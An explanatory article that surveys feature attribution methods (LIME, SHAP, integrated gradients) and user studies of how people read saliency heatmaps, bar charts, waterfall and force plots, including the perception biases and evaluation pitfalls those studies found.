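# Do feature attribution visualizations help people understand model predictions?

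## What a feature attribution display shows and how its usefulness is measured

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a single prediction by a machine learning model. These parts, called features, may be the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a table. Developers usually show the scores as colours laid over the input (a saliency map, or heatmap) or as bars. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrated the idea with a model that predicts flu. Their display marks "sneeze" and "headache" in green as reasons for the prediction, and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against it. They argued that a doctor who sees this is much better placed to decide whether to trust the model.

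Whether the doctor is better placed depends on what the explainee (the person who receives the explanation) takes from the display and then does with it, so computing better scores cannot settle the question.

Formally, an attribution method is a function. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) defines it for text as $E_f: \Sigma^n \to \mathbb{R}^n$. For a given model $f$, the function takes a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one number per token and nothing else, so any effect that two words have only in combination must be included in the number for one word or the other.

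### Three ways to compute the scores

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, treats the model as a black box. To explain the prediction for one review, the software makes many copies of it with random sets of words removed and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear equation that predicts the model's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score, and a cap on the number of words with a nonzero score keeps the list short. For photographs, the software greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. LIME exposed a fault in one classifier, which distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy but relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The equation only has to fit near the input being explained, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that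 if the model is highly non-linear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the model has only the words in the set $S$. Add the words one at a time, note how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives, and average that change over every possible order of arrival. For a set $N$ of $n$ words this gives the Shapley value

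$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change from adding word $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley values sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the output for the whole text minus the output for no text. SHAP is "additive" in this sense. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. Game theorists use "additivity" to mean that the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each. LIME also produces a sum of scores, but Lundberg and Lee showed that its usual settings do not guarantee that the sum matches the model's output.

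Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so the meaning of an absent feature is less clear than the formula suggests. SHAP software averages the model's output over values that the missing features might have had. Those values can come from the whole dataset, or only from cases that resemble the input in the features still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two choices give the same Shapley values when the features are independent and different values otherwise.

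Integrated gradients needs access to the model's gradients, meaning how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral reference input $x'$, such as a black image, and turn it into the real input $x$ in small steps along a straight line. They average the gradient over the steps and multiply by the distance the feature has moved:

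$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The gradient at the input can miss a feature's effect because the output may have levelled off by that point. In their example, the output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the feature caused the entire increase in output. Averaging over the path includes the gradients from the climb, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. The scores also sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

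### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose a sentiment model gives praise positive scores and complaints negative scores. It scores the empty text 0, "not" alone −0.20, "bad" alone −0.60 and "not bad" +0.30. Two words can be added in two orders, so the Shapley calculation fits in a small table.

| Order of arrival | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.20 − 0 = −0.20 | 0.30 − (−0.20) = +0.50 |
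| "bad", then "not" | 0.30 − (−0.60) = +0.90 | −0.60 − 0 = −0.60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | **+0.35** | **−0.05** |

The two values sum to +0.30, the model's output for the phrase. A heatmap would give "not" a strong tint in the colour for positive scores and "bad" a tint of the negative colour so faint that a reader might miss it. (The colours themselves are a matter of convention. Red means evidence against the prediction in the flu example, while Sundararajan and colleagues use it for positive scores in text.) A bar chart would look like this, with one block for every 0.05:

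```
            0
  not       |███████   +0.35
  bad      █|          −0.05
```

Neither picture shows that the two words interact, which is the most important fact about this model. Their separate scores add up to −0.80, but together they score +0.30, a difference of +1.10. The Shapley formula splits that difference evenly, adding 0.55 to each word's separate score, so "not" goes from −0.20 to +0.35 and "bad" from −0.60 to −0.05. A different model with no interaction, which scores "not" alone at +0.35 and "bad" alone at −0.05, would produce an identical heatmap and bar chart for "not bad". Someone who concludes from the display that "bad" alone is nearly neutral would therefore be wrong about the first model, which scores it at −0.60.

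The scores also depend on which text is used for comparison. If that text is "bad" instead of the empty text, "not" receives the whole change of +0.90 and "bad" receives nothing. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case with two multiplied numbers and conclude that both answers are valid, each for its own comparison. If a heatmap has no caption, the reader can't tell which comparison it uses.

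Real models behave like the toy one. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6%. They then applied integrated gradients to its own scores to get a score for each pair of words, and the pair "not bad" had a positive score in DistilBERT. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words singly give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, yet hiding "never" makes the model's prediction negative. The paper's algorithm searches for such combinations in inputs of around 1,000 parts, where earlier interaction methods handled only about 20, and it was run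 on language models as well as on a small classifier. Information about word combinations can therefore be obtained, but a display with one colour per word can't show it.

### Four meanings of "help"

The claim that a feature attribution display helps people may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own test: that they read the scores correctly, that they can predict the model's output, that they make better decisions with the model's advice, or that they feel they understand the model.

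To test how people read a display, researchers can ask them about the display itself. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with the words coloured, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. The researchers generated the scores behind the colours at random, without a model, because they wanted to know how people perceive a score regardless of its origin. A given shade has no single correct rating, so they checked whether things that should be irrelevant, such as word length, raised or lowered the ratings.

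Predicting the model's output is more demanding. In forward simulation, participants study some inputs and the model's outputs, then guess its output for new inputs. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested this with two classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones: a logistic regression and BERT, an early transformer language model. People are only about 60% accurate at that task, compared with 88% and 90% for the two models, so participants had few opinions of their own to rely on. Arora and colleagues also had participants edit reviews to lower the model's confidence, reasoning that a person may learn a few of the associations a model uses without being able to combine them into a prediction.

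Accurately predicting a model's output is only partial evidence of understanding the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some participants accurately predicted a simulated AI's outputs but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

Doctors and loan officers need to decide cases correctly and seldom need to predict a model's output. In a decision test, participants answer the real question with the model's recommendation in view, and researchers score their answers against the truth. It is useful to report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, because an explanation that only makes people more likely to accept the recommendation will raise accuracy in the first group and lower it in the second. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance.

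The feeling of understanding is the easiest to measure, by questionnaire, but it doesn't always match the other measures. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowdworkers looked at saliency maps for image classifiers and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to the model. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

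### Baselines, placebos and leaked answers

A score on any of these tests means little without a baseline, the condition a study compares it with. The baseline that isolates an explanation's effect is the same model's prediction without the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used both this baseline and one in which people worked alone. Participants judged whether photographed meals exceeded a given share of fat. Those working alone got 46% right, those with an AI's recommendation 68%, and those with a recommendation and an explanation 74%. Accuracy with the explained AI was 28 points higher than without any AI, but the recommendation alone accounted for 22 of those points and the explanation added six. The two baseline groups had only 18 and 19 people, so none of these figures is very exact.

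Even then, an explanation may have an effect only because it puts more on the screen and looks like a justification. A placebo explanation controls for this by looking like an explanation without giving any information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) divided 30 people among three versions of a nutrition recommender, which gave no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They report that the empty explanation may produce about as much trust as the real one. A study of 30 people cannot show that the two are equal, but the result is a reason to be wary of trust ratings collected without a placebo control. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) applied this control to feature attributions.

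Placebos can be harmful. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of saliency map experiments, describes a study in which people who saw placebo maps unrelated to the AI predicted the AI less accurately than people who saw no map. A real map could therefore beat the placebo and still be no better than no map, so a careful study compares it with both.

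In forward simulation, an explanation that participants can see while they guess may give away the answer. With the "not bad" chart, for example, anyone who can add +0.35 and −0.05 knows that the model's output was positive, without having learned anything about how the model treats negation. Arora and colleagues therefore showed highlights during training and removed them for the test. Removing them means that the test also measures memory. Participants in an earlier study of this kind had complained that they could not remember what they had seen, so Arora and colleagues put one test review after every two training reviews.

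Baer and colleagues solved the problem differently, by keeping the explanation on screen. Their participants saw a line chart with a highlighted section and guessed whether the AI would label it Class A or Class B, 20 times with feedback and 20 times without. The highlight showed where the evidence was but not which class it favoured, so participants still had to learn the rule.

### When the measures disagree

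Buçinca and colleagues tested whether simpler evaluations predict the results of more demanding ones by running the meal task in two versions. In one, 183 people guessed what the AI would decide, which is a proxy for real use. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with explanations. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of ingredients the AI had recognised. Neither is a feature attribution, and the AI was a simulation with 75% accuracy, so the results bear on the choice of test and not on heatmaps themselves.

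| Measure | Four similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's decision: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Guessing the AI's decision: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Own decision: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision, AI right: correct | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision, AI wrong: correct | 63% | 48% |

There was no noticeable difference between the two explanations in how accurately people guessed the AI's decisions. But when people made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, those shown similar plates caught the error far more often. Trust was also a poor guide to which explanation helped people catch errors. People who guessed the AI's decisions trusted the similar plates more, while people who made their own decisions trusted the ingredient list more, even though they were worse at spotting mistakes with it. The differences in trust were small, but a repeat of both experiments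 gave the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort is the cause. Guessing the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a plate of food can skip it and accept the AI's advice. A small follow-up is consistent with this. Eleven people made real decisions while thinking aloud, which also forces attention, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, like those who had guessed the AI's decision.

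*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of making saliency maps, using questionnaires and performance tasks completed by 166 people, and mathematical scores of the maps themselves. The three kinds of measure did not agree on which method was best.

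## How readers misjudge the importance of highlighted words

A heatmap can only help people who read the scores correctly from its colours. If "terrible" and "of" have the same shade of red, the attribution method gave them the same score. A reader who thinks "terrible" counted for more has misread the display before trying to predict or decide anything. Schuff and colleagues looked for such errors in three experiments, and *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) added two more on the effect of adjacent words. People mostly followed the colours in these experiments, but irrelevant factors such as word length also shifted their answers.

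### Why the colours were random

For their main experiment, Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 laypeople on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate the importance of coloured words. The researchers told them that a model was judging whether reviews were positive or negative, and that redder words had influenced it more. The sentences came from real reviews and had at most about eleven words and punctuation marks. Participants rated one randomly chosen word or punctuation mark per sentence on the seven-point scale. Everyone saw the same 150 sentences in a different order, which produced 7,500 ratings. Three trap sentences caught people who weren't paying attention. The researchers left out a practice round so they could see whether people's readings of the colours would change with experience.

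The colours represented random scores from 0 (white) to 1 (pure red), and software drew new scores for each participant. Randomness made it possible to separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of the word itself. A real sentiment model would probably give "wonderful" a high score, so the word would nearly always be dark red. If people then rated it as important, nobody could tell whether they were responding to the colour or to the word. With random scores, "wonderful" can be dark red for one participant and pale pink for the next.

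Random scores also cover the whole range of shades evenly, and they include explanations that make no sense, such as a dark red full stop in a positive review. Schuff and colleagues wanted such cases because a model's reasoning may really be senseless, and an explanation is useful only if it can show that.

### Separating colour from everything else

Random colours don't solve every problem, since the other properties of words still go together. Long words tend to be rarer than short ones, for example, and a word's rank in its sentence depends partly on its own score. A simple comparison of the average ratings for long and short words would mix these influences up. The researchers therefore fitted an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates all the influences at once. It assumes that each rating comes from a hidden, continuous amount of perceived importance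 $u$, which is a sum of separate contributions:

$$u = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + b_{\text{person}} + b_{\text{sentence}}$$

The word "additive" refers to this sum. Each $f$ is a flexible curve that can rise, fall or bend to fit the ratings, and the fitting procedure flattens it towards a constant if the ratings provide little evidence for a bend. The full analysis also included terms for pairs of influences, such as word length and colour.

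"Mixed" refers to the $b$ terms, which give each person their own baseline and their own sensitivity to colour. Some people rate everything highly, and some react to colour more strongly than others. Without these terms, a few generous raters could create a false effect of, say, word length. Participants clearly differed in both ways.

The regression is "ordinal", meaning that it estimates the cut points on the hidden scale where one rating gives way to the next, instead of assuming that the seven ratings are evenly spaced. For the English reviews, the cut points were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22, so a word with $u = 6$ most likely gets a 5. The cut points are about two units apart, so raising $u$ by one unit raises the rating by about half a point.

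### What shifted the ratings in the English reviews

Readers rated darker words as more important across nearly the whole range of colour. Five other factors had statistically significant effects on the ratings, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce effects as large.

Ratings rose with the length of a word up to about eight characters, and fell for longer words. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the coloured box behind each word, which is wider for longer words and so puts more red on the screen at the same shade. In a later experiment, they also showed scores as bars whose size did not depend on the word, and the effect of length disappeared. This counts against the alternative explanation that short words such as "of" seem unimportant to people, because they should have seemed just as unimportant next to a bar. The fall after eight characters has no good explanation yet.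 Designers of text displays know about word length bias but don't always correct for it. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) presents a tool that shades salient words yellow, and mentions the bias without correcting for it.

Two of the influences suggest that people judge a shade by comparing it with the shades around it. The same colour got a lower rating when it ranked lower among the words of its sentence, so a medium red word seems more important among pale words than among dark ones, even with the same score. Words in longer sentences also got lower ratings. The proposed reason is that longer sentences show more shades and a wider range of them, and people hesitate to give the highest ratings without a fixed "maximum red" to compare with. Some participants described comparing shades this way in their comments. One counted four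 levels of highlighting in "Absolutely amazing job !" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it was the third darkest.

Researchers describe similar problems with other uses of highlighting. According to *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), a paper on marking biased phrases in news, a highlight's effect depends on how many highlights there are and how strongly they contrast with the text. People also find the values of continuous bars hard to interpret without reference points, according to the paper.

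Importance ratings also varied with a word's sentiment. They were lowest for neutral to slightly positive words and higher for strongly positive or strongly negative ones. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as substitution, in which people asked what was important to the model partly answer the easier question of what would be important to them. This is a form of belief bias, in which people judge what a model did by what they find believable themselves. One participant rated the full stop in "Room was amazing ." as a 3 because they were unsure why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

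That participant evidently saw the colour and didn't quite believe it. Participants were asked what they thought had been important to the model, and many of the random colours were absurd, so some disbelief was reasonable. But such disbelief is a problem when people use heatmaps to check a model. If a classifier wrongly relies on full stops, readers who discount the red full stop will miss the fault.

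Finally, ratings rose gradually during the experiment and had not levelled off by the 150th sentence. The researchers suspect that people start cautiously, to leave room for more extreme cases, and adjust as they learn the range of colours. Someone who checks a model with a handful of heatmaps may therefore read them differently from someone who has seen a hundred.

The comments also showed that people treated very pale words as if they had no colour at all, a habit the regression did not test. One person gave a symbol a 1 because it "has no color code around it at all", and another guessed that the model "probably didn't even notice" a last name. The scores have no cutoff between a little influence and none. Readers like these would see the faint tint on "bad" in the "not bad" heatmap and conclude that the model had ignored the word.

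Compared with colour, all five influences were small. *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (Schuff, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that covers the same experiments, plots the curves on the hidden scale. Going from white to pure red raises perceived importance by more than ten units, enough to move a rating almost from one end of the seven-point scale to the other. Each of the other influences accounts for less than about one unit between the lowest and highest points of its curve. That is half a rating point at most, or roughly the effect of darkening a word by a tenth of the colour range. The small influences can still add up, so a short, neutral word that is paler than its neighbours in a long sentence could be rated about one point lower than a word of the same colour under the most favourable conditions.

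### German sentences and real attribution scores

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings, to find out whether the results were peculiar to English reviews. The colours were random again, but participants believed that the model was checking facts. Colour, word length, sentence length and order of presentation all had significant effects, as in English. The curves differed a little. Ratings rose with word length up to about 15 characters instead of eight, perhaps because German words are longer. The upward drift in ratings levelled off about halfway through the experiment. The German sentences were longer, so participants saw more coloured words per sentence and may have got used to the range of colours sooner. Rank within the sentence had no significant effect, and the researchers did not test sentiment.

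A word's position in the sentence, its capitalization and its grammatical role affected ratings in German, though they had not in English. Words entirely in capitals got ratings about one point higher than lower-case words of the same colour, though this estimate is very imprecise. A capital first letter, which is common in German because every noun has one, added about a quarter of a point. Among grammatical categories, expressions of time such as "today" and number words such as "one" stood out, with ratings roughly a point higher than punctuation marks of the same colour. The researchers suggest that times and numbers matter more for deciding whether a statement is true than for deciding whether a review is positive. If so, people gave extra weight to the words they would have used to make the decision themselves, which resembles the effect of sentiment in the English reviews.

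The German comments fit that interpretation. One person gave a punctuation mark a 1 because it was only a grammatical sign and hardly relevant to an AI. Another gave a full stop a 2 and said the AI had rated it too highly. People like this were judging whether the model was right instead of reporting what the display showed about it.

A third experiment replaced the random colours with integrated gradients scores for a sentiment classifier. Sixty new participants rated words in 150 English review sentences, 50 shown as ordinary heatmaps and the rest in two alternative displays. With the heatmaps, word length and rank within the sentence again significantly affected the ratings, and word frequency did for the first time. Sentence length, order of presentation and sentiment had no significant effect, although sentiment came close (p = 0.06).

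The missing effects are only weak evidence that real scores protect readers. This experiment produced 3,000 ratings of heatmaps, well under half as many as the first, so small effects were harder to detect. The effect of sentiment is also harder to isolate when the scores are real. A sentiment classifier is likely to give emotional words high scores, so the words that people find important are often the ones with dark colours, which makes it hard for a regression to separate the two influences. The effect of word length, however, clearly does not depend on random colours.

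### Neighbouring words

People read in phrases, but a heatmap scores and colours each word separately. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a company headquartered in New York, where "New" and "York" get separate scores. When people judge how important "York" was to the model, does the colour of "New" affect their answer?

The researchers used 150 sentences from Wikipedia, which has many names and fixed expressions. They told participants that the model was deciding whether each sentence stated a fact, and asked the same rating question as before. In one experiment, 64 people saw random scores. In the other, 36 saw SHAP scores for BART, a pre-trained language model used as a fact checker.

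For every rated word, the regression included its difference in colour from the word on its left and from the word on its right. It estimated the effects of these differences separately for neighbours that formed a phrase with the rated word and those that did not, and it controlled for most of the influences from the earlier experiments.

Two words counted as a phrase only if they formed the smallest grammatical unit in the sentence's parse tree and were among the most strongly associated eighth of word pairs in seven million Wikipedia sentences. "Ice hockey" and "New Zealand" pass both tests. Without the grammatical test, pairs such as "is a" and "has been" would also have counted as phrases because they occur together so often.

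When the scores were random, a neighbouring word's effect depended on whether it belonged to the phrase. The darker "New" was, the more important "York" seemed. Psychologists call this assimilation, because the judgement moves towards the neighbour. It occurred when the rated word's colour was between a quarter and three quarters of full red. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, called contrast. For example, a dark "since" after "York" made "York" seem less important. Left and right neighbours had unequal effects, and a right-hand neighbour within the phrase had no detectable effect.

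Jacovi and colleagues relate this to a psychological theory of attention in which people who focus on a whole tend to judge its parts alike, while those who focus on details tend to judge each one against the next. A familiar phrase may encourage readers to focus on the whole, while a pair of unrelated words may encourage them to focus on each word. The experiments did not test this explanation.

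With SHAP scores, the only significant effect came from right-hand neighbours within a phrase, the one kind that had made no difference with random scores. In the example, ratings of "New" now shifted towards the colour of "York" when "New" was pale, and away from it when "New" was a medium shade. The researchers suspect the difference arises because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not.

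The two experiments give good evidence that neighbouring words affect how important a word seems to readers, but much weaker evidence for any particular rule about how they do so. The contrast effect from unrelated words on the left is the most secure of the random-score results (p = 0.002). The assimilation effect from "New" to "York" is less secure (p = 0.04), and its p-value rises to 0.08 when the researchers define phrases with a different measure of association. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a proof of existence, which shows that such effects can occur in a common kind of display.

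Neighbouring words also appear to have a larger effect with SHAP scores than with random ones. In Schuff's plots for random scores, neighbours shift perceived importance by up to about one unit, while darkening the word itself from a quarter to three quarters of full red adds five to six and a half. With SHAP scores, the right-hand neighbour in a phrase shifts perceived importance over a range of about two and a half units, and the same darkening adds only about one to four and a half, depending on the neighbour's colour. A neighbour could therefore matter nearly as much as the word's own shade. This estimate is based on 36 people and on scores that did not cover the colour range evenly, so it may not hold up, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect is always negligible.

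Assimilation can also help readers understand the model. In the "not bad" example, a reader who thinks "bad" is more important because "not" is strongly coloured misreads the score for "bad", but understands more accurately how the model treats the phrase. Based on their results, Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations of text should keep giving scores word by word.

Images raise a similar issue because every pixel has neighbours on all sides. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that people read a saliency map differently depending on whether its high scores are concentrated in one area or spread out.

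### Which effects recur

The Wikipedia experiments also retested most of the earlier influences. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant effect on the ratings (p below 0.05). The integrated gradients column covers only the ordinary heatmaps.

| Influence | English reviews, random scores | German sentences, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP |
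|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 25 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of presentation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capitalization | no | yes | no | yes | no |
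| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no | not tested | not tested |
| Word position | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |

Only colour and word length had an effect in every experiment, across two languages, two tasks and three sources of scores. Order of presentation had the next most consistent effect. The effect of sentence length looks less reliable than it did after the first two experiments, because none of the three later ones found it. Jacovi and colleagues write that the effect of capitalization held with SHAP scores too, but the p-value they report (0.71) contradicts this, and with random scores the effect was only just significant.

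Grammatical role had an effect in all three fact-checking experiments and in neither of the two sentiment experiments. One would expect this if people apply their own idea of which words matter for the task. But the fact-checking experiments also used different texts, with longer sentences and more names and dates, so the difference may not be due to the task.

All five experiments tested laypeople on single sentences, using one colour that showed only how much each word mattered. Many real heatmaps have a second colour for words that count against the prediction, and the experiments did not measure how often people confuse the two. They also did not test how well specialists read heatmaps of long documents. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) comes closer to that situation, using medical documents with highlights on the words a model had attended to. Users rated the highlights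 at about 3 out of 5 for helpfulness at best, and the ratings varied with the type of article and how the highlights were drawn. They rated the model's predicted probability at more than 4. These ratings measure only how helpful users found the displays, and a reader may find a display helpful but still misjudge it.

Ratings of importance can't show whether people make worse decisions, and participants in the five experiments never had to predict an output or act on a model's advice. An error of half a point on a seven-point scale may do no harm when one word is dark red and the rest are nearly white, since readers will still pick out that word. The risk is greater when several words have similar scores, because a few extra letters or a darker neighbour could change which one a reader takes to be the main reason for the prediction. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare the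 decisions people make with an ordinary heatmap and with one that corrects for these effects, which neither team did.

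## Heatmaps, bar charts and other ways to draw an attribution

Some errors readers make with heatmaps, such as those caused by word length, come from how the scores are drawn and not from the scores themselves. Drawing the same scores differently might avoid these errors.

### Four drawings of the same scores

A text heatmap shades each word in the sentence by its score, so readers can see at once where the model's evidence lies. It is harder to judge the size of a score from its shade. Bar charts show size better because all the bars start from the same zero line. Readers can rank the features by bar length and tell whether each one counts for or against the prediction by which side of the line its bar is on.

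SHAP software popularised two further drawings, the waterfall plot and the force plot, mostly for data in tables. Both show how the scores add up to the gap between the model's average prediction and the prediction for one case. Suppose that a model values the average house at $200,000 and a particular house at $220,000. The number of rooms adds $50,000, the local crime rate takes off $20,000 and the tax rate takes off $10,000. In thousands of dollars, the three drawings look like this:

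```
BAR CHART
  rooms              |██████████  +50
  crime rate     ████|            −20
  tax rate         ██|            −10
                     0

WATERFALL PLOT (read upwards, starting from 200)
  rooms       ██████████      170 → 220
  crime rate  ████            190 → 170
  tax rate        ██          200 → 190
              170   200 220

FORCE PLOT (the two sides meet at the prediction, 220)
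         rooms          crime   tax
  >>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>|<<<<<<<<|<<<<
  170         200     220           250
```

In the waterfall plot, each bar starts where the one below it stopped, so the reader can follow the sum from the average to the prediction. However, bars with different starting points are harder to compare. The force plot puts everything on one line, with the features that raise the predicted price on one side and those that lower it on the other. The bar chart shows neither the average nor the prediction, and readers have to add up the contributions themselves.

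### Bars and corrected colours for text

Schuff and colleagues compared three displays in their experiment with integrated gradients scores: an ordinary heatmap, a heatmap with corrected colours, and bars drawn separately from the words. The 60 participants gave 9,000 ratings in total, 3,000 for each display. The top and bottom of each bar's drawing area marked the highest and lowest possible scores.

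The corrected heatmap relies on the regression from the first English experiment, which predicts how important a word will seem from its colour and its other properties. If the regression predicts that readers will overrate a word, the software makes it paler. If it predicts that they will underrate the word, the software makes it darker. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a neutral point of comparison. The software generates 10,001 random combinations of properties, such as word length, sentence length and sentiment. It predicts how important a medium red would seem in each, and keeps the combination with the median prediction as the reference, $x_{\text{ref}}$.
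2. Predict how important word $i$ will seem with its present colour $s_i$ and its own properties $x_i$. Call this $u(s_i, x_i)$. The software averages the prediction over all 50 people and 150 sentences of the first experiment, so that no single participant's habits dominate.
3. Subtract the predicted importance of the word's original colour in the reference setting. The difference is the predicted bias, $b_i = u(s_i, x_i) - u(s_i^{\text{orig}}, x_{\text{ref}})$.
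4. Move the colour a small step against the bias, without going below white or above pure red. In round $k$ of $K$, with a starting step of $\alpha$,

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i - \alpha\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{K}\right)^2 \operatorname{sgn}(b_i).$$

5. Go on to the next word, and work through the sentence again and again with smaller and smaller steps. The software has to change one word at a time because each change can alter how the other words rank.

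In "many thanks 2scompany ...", 100 rounds of the procedure made "thanks" paler and the other parts darker. By the regression's estimate, the procedure removed 84% of the bias in "I remain unhappy ." and all of it in "Horrible service .". These figures are only predictions, and the 9,000 ratings tested the procedure itself.

The bar charts removed the effect of word length on people's ratings. With corrected colours, length still affected the ratings, in a new pattern that Schuff and colleagues consider just as distorting as the old one. The colour correction did keep ratings level over the course of the experiment, whereas they had drifted upwards in earlier experiments. But the drift with ordinary heatmaps was not statistically significant this time, so there was little to remove. Most of the other biases remained with both the bar charts and the corrected colours. Schuff and colleagues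 had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to stop people from judging a score by its rank in the sentence, but they did not find this.

Compared with the ordinary heatmap, bars also lowered ratings overall by roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, and corrected colours raised them by roughly 0.7. There is no correct rating for a given score, so neither shift made the ratings better or worse.

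Bars seem the safer of the two remedies. Colour correction gives different shades to words with the same score, so a reader who compares the shades literally will wrongly conclude that the scores differ. Bars remove the length effect and still show the actual scores.

A simpler change is to use different colours. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested three colour schemes for heatmaps, including Cividis, which was made for people with colour vision deficiency. They asked 455 people to judge from the heatmap whether an image classifier's prediction was correct. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, and the colour scheme made no significant difference. The 78 participants with a visual impairment were about as accurate as the others but reported less confidence and more effort, and Cividis did not narrow that gap. A colour scheme has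 little chance to show an advantage when nearly everyone is guessing, so colour might still matter in a task that people can do.

### Bar charts against waterfall and force plots

Waterfall and force plots show more information than bar charts, but readers may not take it in. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 546 people in total, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees to predict Boston house prices from 12 features.

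In the first experiment, 267 people each saw two of the three displays, each for a different house, and answered nine quiz questions per display. Two questions were about the size of the scores, such as which feature contributed most. Four were about direction, such as which features lowered the price. The other three tested whether people could combine scores, for example to find the joint effect of two features. The percentages below come from the regression that Collaris and colleagues fitted to the answers, and describe a typical participant.

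| Correct answers about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Across all nine questions, people scored about six percentage points lower with force plots than with bar charts. They also found force plots less informative. The gap in scores was clearest when the force plot was the first display people saw, and those who had already worked with another display did better with it.

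Bar charts and waterfall plots did not differ significantly overall. Readers did slightly better on direction and additivity with waterfall plots when they saw them second, so these plots may help practised readers a little. That would be a small benefit for a display designed to show additivity.

Participants were also asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP score gives a feature's share of one prediction, and the model may respond differently when that feature changes. Yet 91% of participants expected a rise or a fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for instance that more crime must mean cheaper houses. None of the three displays prevented this mistake, which concerns what the score means rather than how large it looks. Excluding this question did not change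 the result of the comparison between displays.

The force plot's unusual layout might partly explain its lower scores. In the SHAP software, it puts features that raise the prediction on the left, while bar charts put them on the right. A second experiment with 279 new people tested a force plot with its sides switched and a waterfall plot flipped to read from top to bottom. Neither redesign clearly improved the scores, though there was weak evidence that the force plot fell less far behind.

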